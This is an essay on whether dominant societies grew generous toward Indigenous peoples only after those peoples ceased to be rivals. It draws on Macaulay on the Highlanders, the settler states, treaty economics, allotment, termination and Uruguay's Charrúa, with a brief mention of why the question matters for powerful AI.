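# Generosity after a weaker group stops being a rival

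## The claim that generosity came after defeat

Between the sixteenth century and the early twentieth, European states and their colonists took most of the land of North America, Australia and New Zealand from the peoples who already lived there. Historians call this dispossession, the taking of a people's land and resources by force, fraud, law or unequal purchase. In the twentieth century several of the countries that grew out of it changed course. They gave Indigenous people citizenship, paid some compensation, handed back some land and wrote Indigenous rights into statutes and constitutions. All of these count as recognition, meaning any act by which a dominant group treats a weaker one as having claims on it. (The dominant group is the society that holds most of the force, land and law-making power in the relationship.)

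Most of this recognition came late. This may be because a dominant group becomes generous towards a weaker one mainly after the weaker group has stopped being a rival, when it can no longer do much harm and has little that the dominant group wants. If this hypothesis is right, the generosity deserves less credit than it usually gets. The hypothesis also matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence far more powerful than humans, because they want to know how the strong behave once the weak pose no threat.

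### The Highlanders before and after 1745

Macaulay gives an early and very clear version of the idea in chapter 13 of *The History of England from the Accession of James the Second* (1855), where he discusses the Gaelic-speaking clans of the Scottish Highlands. The clans lived under their own chiefs, stole cattle from Lowland farmers and supplied fighters for the risings that tried to restore the exiled Stuart kings. Before 1745, Macaulay writes, the English seldom thought about the Highlander, and when they did they saw "a filthy abject savage, a slave, a Papist, a cutthroat, and a thief."

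In 1745 a Stuart army marched as far south as Derby, and contempt gave way to fear and rage. The government crushed the rising at Culloden the next year, then broke the power of the chiefs, disarmed the clans and banned Highland dress. In Macaulay's telling, the public mood reversed almost as soon as this was done. Londoners who had jeered at the prisoners now called the victorious commander a butcher, and educated readers took newly forged Gaelic epics for ancient poetry. In 1822 George IV came to Edinburgh and wore Highland costume as a compliment to Scotland; *The King's Jaunt*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Parliament had outlawed the plaid after Culloden. Macaulay attributes the change in mood to safety, and he gives the same explanation for changing views of the scenery, since travellers called the mountains hideous while robbers lived in them and found them sublime once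 there were roads, bridges and inns.

The passage is persuasive, but Macaulay compressed the timing. The first of the forged epics appeared in the early 1760s, Parliament lifted the ban on Highland dress in 1782, and the royal visit came 76 years after Culloden. Most of the travellers who published accounts of the Highlands in roughly the first thirty years after the rising still wrote as Whigs, sympathetic to the side that had won. Macaulay, also a Whig, approved of the conquest, and his own portrait of the clans is full of contempt.

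Macaulay's evidence is also nearly all about taste. Poems, costumes and tourism gave the Highlanders nothing they could live on, and landlords kept evicting Highland tenants to make room for sheep during the decades when the public came to love tartan. Macaulay notes that people began to praise the old chiefs just when the chiefs had become mere landlords. The Highlanders' military usefulness could also explain the change of heart. Macaulay remarks that a pacified Highlands would add greatly to the kingdom's strength in war, and the British army did recruit Highland regiments in large numbers from the 1750s. It is hard to separate the effect of this usefulness from the effect of the Highlanders no longer being a threat.

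The Irish nationalist John Mitchel quoted Macaulay's passage in a chapter that appears online as Library Ireland's *Vilification of the Celtic Irish*. He argued that English writers had ridiculed the Scots only while Scotland resisted English rule, and that they now abused the Irish for the same reason. Mitchel was a convicted rebel and not neutral, but his reading is a fair inference from Macaulay's. If admiration follows defeat, continued contempt may be a sign that the contest is not over.

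### Four settler states

Settler states are states founded by colonists who stayed and came to outnumber the original inhabitants. The standard cases are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In each of them, the Indigenous population collapsed and armed resistance ended before most of the well-known measures of recognition were introduced.

The dates for the United States are fairly firm. The sociologist C. Matthew Snipp dates the end of hostilities to 1890 in his essay for Carter and Sutch's statistical chapter, *American Indians* (2006). The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States – Race and Hispanic Origin* (2002) lists 248,253 American Indians in 1890 and 237,196 in 1900, the lowest count since the census began to cover reservations. Snipp prefers an estimate of 228,000 for 1890, which would make that year the low point. According to ICT's *How to Make the Census Count for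 Natives*, officials, scholars and even advocates for Indians agreed around 1900 that Indians were doomed.

That belief had an effect like the one Macaulay described. Anthropologists, many of them employed by the federal government, hurried to record every detail of cultures they expected to disappear, a practice later scholars named salvage ethnography. The Census Bureau also took part. In 1894, four years after soldiers killed hundreds of Lakota at Wounded Knee, it published a report on Indians that Snipp describes as a volume of maps, drawings, photographs and accounts of tribal life, unlike anything the bureau published before or since.

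Canada's numbers are less clear. The last large rising, by Métis (people of mixed Indigenous and European descent with their own communities on the plains) and some Cree allies, failed in 1885. The university textbook chapter in eCampusOntario's *Natives by the Numbers* places the Aboriginal population's low point between the 1890s and the years between the world wars, depending on the community, and gives a population of 113,724 for 1921. Yet the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples' *From Time Immemorial* (1996) reports a census estimate of only 102,000 for 1871, down from perhaps 500,000 at first sustained contact, and a book reviewed by Blacklock's Reporter gives about 107,000 for 1900. These figures cannot all be counts of the same population. The textbook attributes the inconsistency to governments that kept changing the definition of an Aboriginal person, often to reduce their own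 obligations.

Australia's figures are less reliable because, until 1967, its constitution said that "aboriginal natives shall not be counted" in the population. Officials applied the rule to people with more than half Aboriginal ancestry and did not try to count everyone in remote areas. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Population of Australia* (1998) therefore has only counts supplemented by estimates, which stay between 80,000 and 100,000 from 1911 to the 1960s. The bureau's later yearbook article, *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population* (2005), gives 93,333 for 1901, compared with at least 315,000 before British settlement, and reports that the decline continued well into the twentieth century. A 1933 newspaper report, *The Aborigines of Australia*, gives 59,719 but excludes everyone of mixed descent.

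| Country | End of major armed resistance | Population low point | Main dates of later recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1890 | 237,196 at the 1900 census | 1924 citizenship for all Indians born in the country; 1934 Indian Reorganization Act; 1975 Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act |
| Canada | 1885 | 1890s to interwar years; no agreed figure, roughly 100,000 to 115,000 | 1960 federal vote without loss of Indian status; 1982 Constitution Act, section 35 |
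| Australia | No agreed date; Bunuba resistance in the Kimberley to 1897, frontier killings to at least 1928 | Early twentieth century; no agreed figure | 1967 referendum; 1992 Mabo judgment; 1993 Native Title Act |
| New Zealand | 1872 | About 42,000 at the 1896 census | 1975 Waitangi Tribunal; 1985 extension of its powers back to 1840 |

The measures in the last column vary widely in kind. The American act of 1924 mostly completed the extension of citizenship to Indians, since Carter and Sutch note that about two thirds already had it through treaties, statutes, naturalization or service in the First World War. It also made all Indians liable to tax. The 1934 act stopped the break-up of reservations into private plots and encouraged tribal governments, and the 1975 act let tribes take over the running of federal programmes that served them. In Canada, section 35 gave constitutional protection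 to the existing rights of First Nations, Inuit and Métis. Australia's 1967 referendum ended the exclusion of Aboriginal people from the population count and let the national parliament make laws for them. In *Mabo*, the High Court accepted for the first time that Indigenous title to land could have survived British annexation. The Waitangi Tribunal hears Māori claims that the Crown broke the treaty it signed with Māori chiefs in 1840. Parliament at first confined it to wrongs committed from 1975 onwards, which excluded nearly everything Māori had lost, and removed that limit ten years later.

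### The two parts of being a rival

In this hypothesis, a rival is a group that can still harm the dominant group or still holds something the dominant group wants. Harm includes raids, open war and the risk that the group will side with a foreign enemy, as the clans did when they fought for a Stuart prince with French backing. The dominant group usually wanted land, but sometimes it wanted water, timber, minerals or labour.

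A group can lose the power to fight long before it stops losing land. In the United States the gap was about forty years. Tribes could no longer fight after 1890, but they still held land. From 1887 the government had been dividing reservations into individual holdings, many of which soon passed to other buyers. Indian-owned land reached its lowest point, about 33 million acres, only in the early 1930s, according to Snipp's essay in Carter and Sutch. The Highlands after Culloden look similar, since the clans were disarmed in the 1740s and the worst evictions came later.

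If a group is a rival only while it can do harm, American policy should have softened in the 1890s. It did not, at least on land. If a group is also a rival while it holds something others want, a turn in the 1930s makes more sense, since the 1934 act came almost exactly when tribes had the least left to take. The timing is suggestive, but this is only one case, and Congress was also rewriting policy in many other areas during the New Deal. Rivalry can also return when a group's possessions become valuable. Reservations that settlers had passed over as barren sometimes turned out to hold oil or valuable minerals.

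### What the order of events cannot settle

The dates in the table do not prove that defeat produced generosity. Conquest in these four countries was largely over by 1900, so any twentieth-century reform would have come after it, whatever the reformers' motives. No settler state of this kind left its Indigenous population unconquered, so there is no case for comparison. The same states were also extending rights to other groups in this period, including women and the poor, and defeat in war does not explain why women got the vote.

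The delays are also a problem for the claim. The first date in the table comes 34 years after the end of fighting in the United States, 75 years after in Canada and 103 years after in New Zealand. If defeat alone brought generosity, it is hard to see why it should take one generation in one place and a century in another. At most, defeat may have been necessary before something else could work. Even that does not fit New Zealand neatly, because its parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, while the wars were still going on. Colonial governments had also signed treaties with Indigenous nations when those nations were strong.

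Indigenous populations were already recovering, in some places quickly, when the larger measures arrived. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 827,255 American Indians (with Alaska Natives) in 1970, more than three times the figure for 1900 and five years before the self-determination act. In Canada, the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples found that the Indigenous population did not return to 500,000 until the early 1980s, when section 35 became law. A growing population has more voters, more organizers and more people who can go to court, so these dates fit the explanation that Indigenous groups were regaining strength at least as well as the explanation that they had become harmless.

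Even this evidence needs care, because the counts also changed with who was recognized as Indigenous. Snipp attributes most of the American growth after 1960 to people who had appeared in an earlier census as white, black or some other race and now reported themselves as Indian, perhaps because the stigma had faded. *Depopulation, disappearance and resurgence* (2006) describes how forced assimilation in the Australian state of Victoria made most people of Aboriginal descent disappear from official statistics, so the census figures of the 1930s were very low.

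Three explanations fit the order of events about equally well. The first is that the dominant group granted recognition because it now had little to lose by doing so, while its concern for the weaker group stayed as small as before. Canada in the late nineteenth century offers some support for this. eCampusOntario's textbook argues that treaties, reserves and industrial schools make sense as temporary measures for peoples whom officials expected to die out or assimilate within a few generations, and a promise to people who will soon be gone requires little sacrifice. The second explanation is moral learning, in which the dominant group comes to give others' interests more weight for moral reasons, and continues to do so even when that requires a large sacrifice. The third is pressure, meaning the consequences that the weaker group and its allies can impose on a dominant group that refuses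 recognition. All three can be partly true of the same law. Telling them apart requires evidence of how people behave when the dominant group has more or less to lose by granting recognition or by refusing it, and a list of dates doesn't record what it stood to lose either way.

### Where the claim does not apply

The hypothesis fits settler states best and fails as a rule about colonialism in general. In India and Algeria the colonized remained the great majority, and they won concessions as their resistance grew. Britain left India in 1947 after nearly three decades of mass campaigns, a large revolt in 1942 and a naval mutiny in 1946. France had about a million European settlers to defend in Algeria and fought there from 1954 to 1962 with hundreds of thousands of troops, then conceded independence to the movement it had been fighting. Both peoples were still rivals, because they could do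 more harm at the end than at the beginning and they lived on the land the empires wanted.

Pressure explains these cases with little need for the other two explanations, although moral opinion in Britain and France did shift. This does not show that pressure explains the settler states, because independence is a different kind of concession from a land claim or a seat in parliament. An imperial power that grants independence gives up its rule and leaves, whereas a settler state that recognizes Indigenous rights goes on governing the country. Population size accounts for much of that difference. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 0.8 per cent of the United States population in 1990, and the Royal Commission projected 2.7 per cent for Aboriginal people in Canada in 1996. A government can concede a lot to a group of that size and still keep nearly all of the land and all of its majority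 in parliament. Māori, who made up nearly 18 per cent of New Zealanders at the 2023 census, are closer to being numerous enough to bargain.

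## How treatment changed as Indigenous groups lost power, then land

For a century or more after contact, long before any Indigenous people could vote, many Indigenous groups could defeat the colonists who lived near them, and colonial governments dealt with them by treaty. These groups later lost the ability to fight but still held a great deal of land, and then they lost most of the land too. In the United States, which has the fullest records, their treatment got worse for about a century before it got better. If a dominant group simply became kinder as its rivals weakened, treatment should have improved at each step.

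### Treaties with groups that could still fight

The Mapuche of southern Chile won major concessions from Spain because they were hard to conquer. In 1598 Mapuche fighters killed the Spanish governor, and within a few years they had driven the Spanish out of seven towns south of the Biobío River. Spain paid for a standing army on the frontier but could not retake the territory. In 1641 a new governor met Mapuche leaders at Quilín and accepted the river as the border, and Spanish officials kept holding such meetings until the end of colonial rule. Despite the peace, soldiers kept raiding for slaves, and the Mapuche rose again in 1655. But the border roughly held for more than two hundred years, until the Chilean republic occupied the territory between 1861 and 1883. Chile then confined the Mapuche to about 500,000 hectares, roughly 5 per cent of the land they had held.

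Britain made a comparable concession in North America in 1763. It had just acquired France's claims to the country between the Appalachians and the Mississippi. The nations around the Great Lakes, which had not agreed to the transfer, attacked, taking most of the British forts in the region and killing or capturing about 2,000 colonists. That October, George III issued a Royal Proclamation that closed the land west of the mountains to settlers and allowed only the Crown to buy it, at a public meeting with the nation concerned. Officials in London had begun work on the policy before news of the war arrived, so the fighting probably sped up the decision more than it caused it. The rule also benefited the Crown, which could pay less for land without competing buyers.

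The new United States at first tried to take Indian land without paying for it. It treated the nations that had sided with Britain as defeated enemies and demanded huge cessions in the Ohio Country, which according to Windisch (2018) united the Indians in a resistance that troubled the government for a decade. In 1791 that alliance destroyed most of an American army. George Washington had warned Congress in 1783 that there was "nothing to be obtained by an Indian War but the Soil they live on", and that buying the soil would cost less. His secretary of war, Henry Knox, made the same calculation, and by 1789 the government had gone back to paying. The geographer David Wishart likewise concludes in the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Treaties* that early U.S. and Canadian treaties proclaimed peace and friendship because neither government had the military power to defeat the Indians.

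In 1840, New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of them with muskets, and about 2,000 Europeans. William Hobson, whom Britain sent to annex the country, arrived with a handful of officials and police. The Treaty of Waitangi, which more than 500 chiefs eventually signed, guaranteed Māori possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them and promised them the rights of British subjects. Britain offered a treaty partly because it was militarily weak there, but also because missionaries and humanitarian reformers had influence in the Colonial Office, and ministers worried about French interest and about private companies buying up land.

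Britain began to settle Australia in 1788, against smaller and more scattered groups without firearms, and made no treaty with any of them. When the settler John Batman drew up his own treaty with Aboriginal leaders near Port Phillip in 1835, the governor declared it void. Yet in 1840 Britain recognized Māori land rights in New Zealand. One of the plainest differences between the two cases is how strong the Indigenous people were, though British officials also believed that Māori, who grew crops, owned land in a way that Aboriginal people did not.

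The last large American example is the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868. For two years Lakota, Cheyenne and Arapaho fighters had attacked the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields that ran through their hunting grounds, and in December 1866 they killed all 81 men in a detachment. According to ICT, the war ended with negotiations, guarantees of hunting rights and the dismantling of the army's forts along the trail. The treaty also reserved the western half of present-day South Dakota for the Lakota and barred any later cession unless three quarters of the adult men consented. Prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, inside the reservation, in 1874. After another war, Congress took the hills in 1877 with signatures from about a tenth of the men.

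These treaties are a problem for the hypothesis because Indigenous peoples obtained borders, or recognition as nations that could refuse to sell land, while they were dangerous. Most twentieth-century reforms offered less. The hypothesis can survive if it covers only recognition that a dominant group could safely have withheld, and excludes terms it accepted to avoid a war. That restriction seems reasonable, but it means that pressure explains much of the earliest recognition. The treaties also become the baseline for judging what came later. In 1934, for example, the Lakota regained some authority over a small part of the land the United States had acknowledged as theirs in 1868.

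Indigenous peoples lost power at very different times. The historian Colin Calloway uses treaties to gauge relative power, and his main example of Native strength is the eighteenth-century Iroquois. Bryan Rindfleisch objects in *Indian Treaties Redux*, his review of Calloway's book for Commonplace, that the Iroquois were unusual. In the same century, the Catawbas and the mission communities of New England were already living on something like reservations.

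### When settlers bought and when they fought

The best-known attempt to explain these choices is the economic model in Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994). In this model, two sides that agree about who would win a war should both prefer a bargain, because war wastes lives and property. Whether they reach one depends on the cost of fighting relative to the cost of negotiating.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives on it. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to the settlers (half of 100, minus 20) and 10 to the tribe (half of 60, minus 20), so any price between 10 and 70 leaves both better off than a war. Now suppose the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 per cent and their cost of fighting falls to 5. Fighting is now worth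 85 to them, so they will pay at most 15, while the tribe expects to lose from a war and would be better off accepting almost any offer. The land still changes hands by treaty, but the highest price the tribe could get has fallen from 70 to 15.

In this model, war breaks out when the two sides fail to reach or keep a bargain. They may disagree about who is stronger. There may be no chief with the authority to bind a whole people, or no government able to restrain its own settlers. Fighting may also come to cost the stronger side so little that bargaining is hardly worth the trouble. If war cost the settlers in the example nothing, even getting the land for free would be worth only 10 more to them than fighting for it, so they would favor war if negotiations cost them more than 10.

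The model fits the broad pattern of American history. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper summary saying that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830. Anderson and McChesney attribute the change partly to a standing army, which meant settlers no longer had to do their own fighting and gave officers a professional interest in war. They also attribute it to conditions on the Plains, where peoples who followed the bison had land claims that outsiders found harder to identify and buy. Accounts of their paper disagree about when the standing army appeared. The summary in Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in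 the American West* to the years after the Civil War.

Settlers could weaken an Indigenous group before bargaining for its land, which a simple choice between raiding and trading leaves out. Kades (2000), in *The dark side of efficiency*, opens with Tocqueville's bitter remark that Americans had dispossessed the Indians "tranquilly, legally, philanthropically". Much of this dispossession happened without a battle, because farmers and their animals spread disease and drove off the game that Indians lived on, and hunger led Indians to sell their land for less. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this kind of pressure. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and disruptive settlement, and the Indigenous group chooses how hard to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and if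 the group rejects it, war follows. In the model, settlers use violence early because it lets them pay less later, and they use more of it against a group with a stronger attachment to its land. Support from activists makes resistance easier, which reduces the violence and raises the price.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo derive these results mathematically and illustrate them with historical episodes, so their model shows what self-interest could produce but doesn't measure its actual effect. Still, neither model depends on a change in how much settlers cared about Indians. Settlers may buy land peacefully because they fear a costly war, and may keep buying it on terms much worse for Indians once that fear has gone. The number of treaties is therefore a poor measure of goodwill, and their terms are more informative.

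### Harsher treaties from the 1820s

The most systematic study of those terms is political scientist Arthur Spirling's *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), which tests whether a change in the law altered what tribes received. Until 1871, the president negotiated Indian treaties and the Senate approved them. The House of Representatives had to fund treaties it had no part in making, and that year it forced an end to the arrangement. American Indian magazine's *1871* quotes the new law, under which no tribe would "be acknowledged or recognized as an independent nation", though Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already in force. Negotiations continued, but they now produced agreements, which both houses had to approve, instead of treaties. Bunk's *Ely Parker’s Ambivalent Legacy* describes a long-standing assumption that 1871 marked a significant break.

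Spirling collected about 600 documents dated between 1784 and 1911, many more than the ratified treaties alone, and converted them to machine-readable text. He measured how similar they were by the short strings of letters they shared. This preserves some word order, which matters because a sentence in which a tribe cedes land to the United States uses nearly the same words as one in which the United States cedes land to a tribe. A scaling method arranged the documents so that similar ones lay close together, and most of the differences between them fell along one dimension. Spirling used well-known treaties to identify what each end represented, and checked the result against the words that appeared there. The documents ranged from those that required little of the tribe to those that took land and resources on harsh terms.

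Because Spirling had placed every document on the same scale, he could see when the average treaty changed. The 1871 reform made little difference. The important change came in the 1820s, before Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. In a summary of the study, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, he writes that treaties became more extractive in that decade as an increasingly powerful United States drove harder bargains with weakening tribes. He attributes the change to the relative economic and military power of the two sides, and concludes that specific institutions matter little to the weaker party when the difference in power is overwhelming.

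Wishart's encyclopedia entry describes a buyer's market for Indian land after 1812, when the balance of population had swung towards the Americans. That timing makes sense because the war that began that year also ended any serious prospect of British help for tribes south of the Great Lakes, and Spain gave up Florida a few years later, so tribes in the east could no longer play one empire off against another. The Supreme Court's 1823 ruling in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Indians could sell land only to the government is a weaker explanation, because colonial governments had restricted private purchases long before and the ruling mostly confirmed that practice.

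*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) examined treaties with the federal government and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land. According to Wishart, payments on the central and northern Plains averaged about ten cents an acre. In Canada, where there was far less open warfare, the Swampy Crees and Chippewas ceded 52,400 square miles in 1871 in return for reserves, schools, farm tools and three dollars a person, with the same sum paid each year afterwards.

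Spirling's scale measures what the treaties required, and officials often failed to deliver what they had promised, so it may understate how badly tribes did. The treaties of the 1850s also involved different peoples from those of the 1790s, so a change in the average can reflect who was signing as well as how the government treated any one people. American power rose throughout the century along with immigration, railways and racial theories about Indians, and a trend over time can't fully separate their effects. Even with these limits, the evidence doesn't support a simple version of the hypothesis, because the terms tribes signed became worse as they lost the power to resist.

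### The Dawes Act and the friends of the Indian

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that tribes in the 1820s were weaker but could still fight. The decades after 1887 are a better test, because armed resistance was almost over and many influential Americans said they wanted to help.

From 1883, a group of reformers who called themselves the Friends of the Indian met each year at a resort hotel at Lake Mohonk, New York. Many were Protestant churchmen, educators and officials. They had good reason to think the existing system was failing, since reservation agents stole supplies, settlers trespassed, and Congress kept moving tribes that had been told they could stay. The reformers believed that a family with its own legal title would be harder to rob, and that private property would turn Indians into self-supporting citizens. One of them, Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts, told the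 1885 meeting that the Cherokee had no paupers and no public debt, but that because they held land in common "there is no selfishness, which is at the bottom of civilization."

The Dawes Act of 1887 authorized the president to divide reservations into individual plots. This policy, called allotment, did not require the tribe's consent. The head of a family received 160 acres, and single adults and children received less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. Owners also became citizens. Once every eligible person had a plot, the government could buy the rest of the reservation as surplus and open it to settlers.

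Indians lost about two thirds of their land between 1887 and 1934, according to figures from the Office of Indian Affairs under John Collier, who became commissioner in 1933. Their holdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. Collier used these figures while campaigning against allotment, but historians still cite them. Snipp's essay gives a lower figure of 33 million acres for the 1930s, perhaps because it leaves out plots that individuals still held in trust. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres went as surplus land or through further cessions. Most of the rest consisted of individual plots that owners or their heirs sold, or that they lost because they could not pay the taxes that fell due once the trust ended.

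Congress, the courts and federal officials also removed protections for Indian land. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could take treaty land without the tribe's consent. In 1906 Congress allowed officials to end the 25-year trust early for any Indian they considered competent, and during the First World War officials ended it for thousands of people who had not asked them to.

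Many of the reformers were probably sincere. They raised money, published exposures of official fraud and got nothing obvious in return. They could care about Indians and still support taking most of their land because they had decided that Indians would be better off without it. Critics at the time saw the danger. In 1880 a minority of the House Committee on Indian Affairs wrote that the real aim of an earlier allotment bill was to get at Indian land, and that doing this in the name of humanity made it worse. A rival reform group, the National Indian Defence Association, opposed allotment without tribal consent. Western politicians who wanted farms for their voters could vote for the same bill as the reformers wanted without sharing their beliefs.

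Allotment confirms that the loss of military power was not enough to end dispossession. It also complicates the version of the hypothesis in which a group remains a rival while it holds land, because sympathy grew in the 1880s, when Indians still held a great deal of land. This sympathy supplied a respectable reason for a policy settlers already favoured.

New Zealand followed a similar course. A Native Land Court established in 1865 converted shared tribal ownership into titles that individuals could sell. By the early twentieth century, most of the remaining Māori land in the North Island had passed to settlers and the Crown. The government had confiscated large areas during the wars, but much of the loss after the fighting came through purchase.

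### After most of the land had gone

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 stopped allotment, extended existing trusts indefinitely, allowed the government to return surplus land that nobody had bought, and authorized up to two million dollars a year to buy more. Tribes could vote on whether to come under the act, and 181 accepted while 77 refused. The Navajo, the largest group to refuse, were angry that Collier's officials were forcing them to slaughter their sheep and goats to prevent erosion.

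The timing of the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 fits the explanation that generosity came when it required little sacrifice. American farm prices had collapsed after 1920, and by 1934 the Plains were in drought and farmers were abandoning their land. In the same year Congress passed the Taylor Grazing Act, which put most of the remaining public range under federal management and in practice ended large-scale homesteading. Few voters were still demanding reservation land, so protecting it denied them little they wanted. Congress also cut much of Collier's original bill, including a proposed court for Indian affairs and a plan to return individual plots to tribal ownership. In later years it appropriated much less for land purchases than the Indian Reorganization Act allowed.

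There is also evidence that thinking had changed. In 1928 the Meriam Report, a large survey commissioned by the Interior Department, documented hunger, disease and bad schools on reservations and blamed allotment for much of the poverty. Collier thought tribal life was valuable and wanted it to survive, which few at Lake Mohonk had believed. New ideas may have decided what the reform contained, while cheap land decided whether Congress would pass it. The events of 1934 alone aren't enough to separate the two influences, because they arrived together.

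In August 1953 Congress resolved to end the separate legal status of Indians "as rapidly as possible", a policy called termination. A terminated tribe lost federal recognition of its government, federal protection of its land against taxes and sale, and most federal health and education services. Over the following decade or so Congress terminated about 109 tribes and bands, many of them very small. Together they had around 12,000 members, roughly 3 per cent of federally recognized Indians, and about 1.4 million acres. A separate 1953 law gave several states criminal jurisdiction over most reservations within their borders, without asking the tribes.

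None of these groups could threaten the United States, but some still held property that others wanted. The Klamath of Oregon owned more than 800,000 acres, much of it valuable pine forest. When Congress terminated the tribe, most members took a cash payment of about $43,000 each, and most of the forest became government property. The Menominee of Wisconsin had a forest and a profitable sawmill, which officials took as proof that they could manage without federal help. They had also won $8.5 million in a lawsuit over the government's mismanagement of the forest. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the chief advocate of termination, told them they would have to accept it before Congress released money for payments to members. After termination took effect in 1961, the tribe's hospital closed and the new Menominee County became the poorest in the state.

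The termination list also included Southern Paiute bands in Watkins's own state, a few hundred very poor people who had little that anyone else wanted, so a desire for timber doesn't explain the whole list. In their case the government stood to save a little money, and Watkins believed he was doing them good. He compared termination to the freeing of the slaves. Like Dawes, he thought equality required Indians to stop living as separate peoples, and he was confident enough of this to act without their informed consent.

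Termination makes even the best version of the hypothesis less reassuring. Having little left to take may have made recognition easier to obtain in 1934, but it did not make it secure. Less than twenty years later, Congress withdrew it to save a modest amount of money and pursue an ideal of equal citizenship. This is roughly what we would expect if recognition came from slight concern and required little sacrifice, since such a commitment can end when it requires slightly more sacrifice or when opinion changes. It is harder to reconcile with moral learning, although supporters of termination could say that they valued Indian interests as much as before and had only misjudged them. The Menominee disagreed with that judgment. Members organized against the policy, lobbied in Washington, and in December 1973 persuaded Congress to restore their recognition as a tribe.

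## Sympathy, apology, money, land and authority: what was given and what it cost

It helps to sort acts of recognition by what the dominant group gives up. George IV's wearing of Highland dress in 1822 took nothing from the dominant group, while the return of the Menominee's legal status in 1973 took some of its control. Sympathy requires only the feeling. An apology or a national symbol may mean giving up a claim to have behaved well. Money comes out of a budget, usually once. Giving up land is a lasting loss, and giving up law-making authority lets the weaker group keep making decisions that the dominant group may dislike.

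If recognition came mainly because the stronger group had to give up little, then sympathy, apology, money, land and authority should have come in roughly that order, and those that required giving up the most should be the least complete. The evidence supports the second prediction much better than the first.

### Mourning for people who seemed to be gone

Sympathy sometimes came early, from the people doing the damage. In *Imperialist Nostalgia* (1989), the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo named the longing that colonial officials, soldiers and missionaries feel for ways of life they have changed or destroyed. In its simplest form, he writes, a person "kills somebody, and then mourns the victim."

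Rosaldo's main example, in *Culture & Truth* (1993), is Wilfrid Turnbull, an American lieutenant in the Philippine Constabulary. In 1909 and 1910 Turnbull hunted the killers of an American ethnographer among the Ilongots, a hill people of northern Luzon. By his own account he destroyed one settlement down to the last sweet potato plant. He also recommended new farming methods and trails to connect the Ilongots with the outside world. He later returned as a prospector, and in 1937 he wrote that the state of the people and their houses shocked him. He thought it would be better to let them follow their own way of life than to leave them half changed. Rosaldo also remembers a missionary who spoke fondly in 1969 of the days before shop-bought shirts, although she had handed out many of the shirts herself.

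Rosaldo thinks this nostalgia makes people who were responsible for the destruction feel like bystanders, because most nostalgia is harmless and people associate it with childhood. His evidence is a close reading of a few people's words, which can't establish how common the feeling was or whether it was insincere. People can honestly regret what they have done. But Turnbull's regret was mostly for the Ilongots of 1909, who could no longer ask him for anything. He suggested better teachers for the Ilongots he met on his return.

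Nostalgia could also be profitable. *Longing for Wonderland* (Ladino, 2004) describes the Indian Field Days, which Yosemite National Park began in 1916 to attract tourists in late summer, with prizes for the best "Indian Warrior costume". Indians living in the valley sold baskets and beadwork and seem to have enjoyed the events. They could stay in their homes, for the time being, as long as they pleased the tourists and met the park's standards of behaviour. Ladino thinks nostalgia can also be used against the powerful, as when the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša used readers' longing for unspoiled nature to criticize the institutions trying to assimilate Indians.

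The historian Brian Dippie's *The Vanishing American* (1982) traces a closely related idea through American policy, the belief that Indians were doomed. Dippie shows that many white Americans treated this as a kind of natural law, and that the belief outlived the evidence for it and shaped policy proposals. Reformers thought removal to the west would delay the end, and assimilation would save individuals by dissolving the tribes. The belief made it easy to be sorry, because it implied that nobody in particular was to blame and that the problem would soon solve itself. In 1913 President Taft broke ground on Staten Island for a colossal statue of an Indian that was to stand over New York harbour as a memorial to the race. The promoters never raised the money to build it.

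Uruguay did more than any of the four settler states to honour a people it believed extinct, the Charrúa, who had lived by hunting and herding on the grasslands. In April 1831 President Fructuoso Rivera invited several Charrúa bands to a meeting at Salsipuedes creek, where his troops attacked them. The official report counted 40 dead and 300 prisoners. The army marched the prisoners to Montevideo, where households took them as servants. In 1833 a Frenchman took four survivors to Paris and exhibited them.

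Fifty-seven years after the attack at Salsipuedes, Juan Zorrilla de San Martín published *Tabaré*, an epic poem about the doomed son of a Charrúa chief and a Spanish captive, which became a national classic. A bronze group called *The Last Charrúas* went up in a Montevideo park in 1938. Uruguayans call the fighting spirit of their football team *garra charrúa*, Charrúa claw. In 2002 the state buried in its National Pantheon the remains of one of the four people taken to Paris, and in 2009 parliament made the anniversary of the attack a day of the Charrúa nation.

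None of this came with land or compensation. By the early 2020s Uruguay had still not ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, the main binding treaty on Indigenous rights. People who identify as Charrúa descendants have been organizing since the late 1980s and asking for more than monuments, but some scholars and officials have doubted whether any Charrúa still exist.

Uruguay's honours for the Charrúa closely fit the explanation that people are generous when it requires little sacrifice. Uruguay, a country of European immigrants between Argentina and Brazil, had its own reasons to want a distinctive ancestor. The poem and the statue may express a little concern for the Charrúa or none at all, and we can't tell which because these honours took so little from anyone.

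### Hume and Nietzsche on kindness from strength

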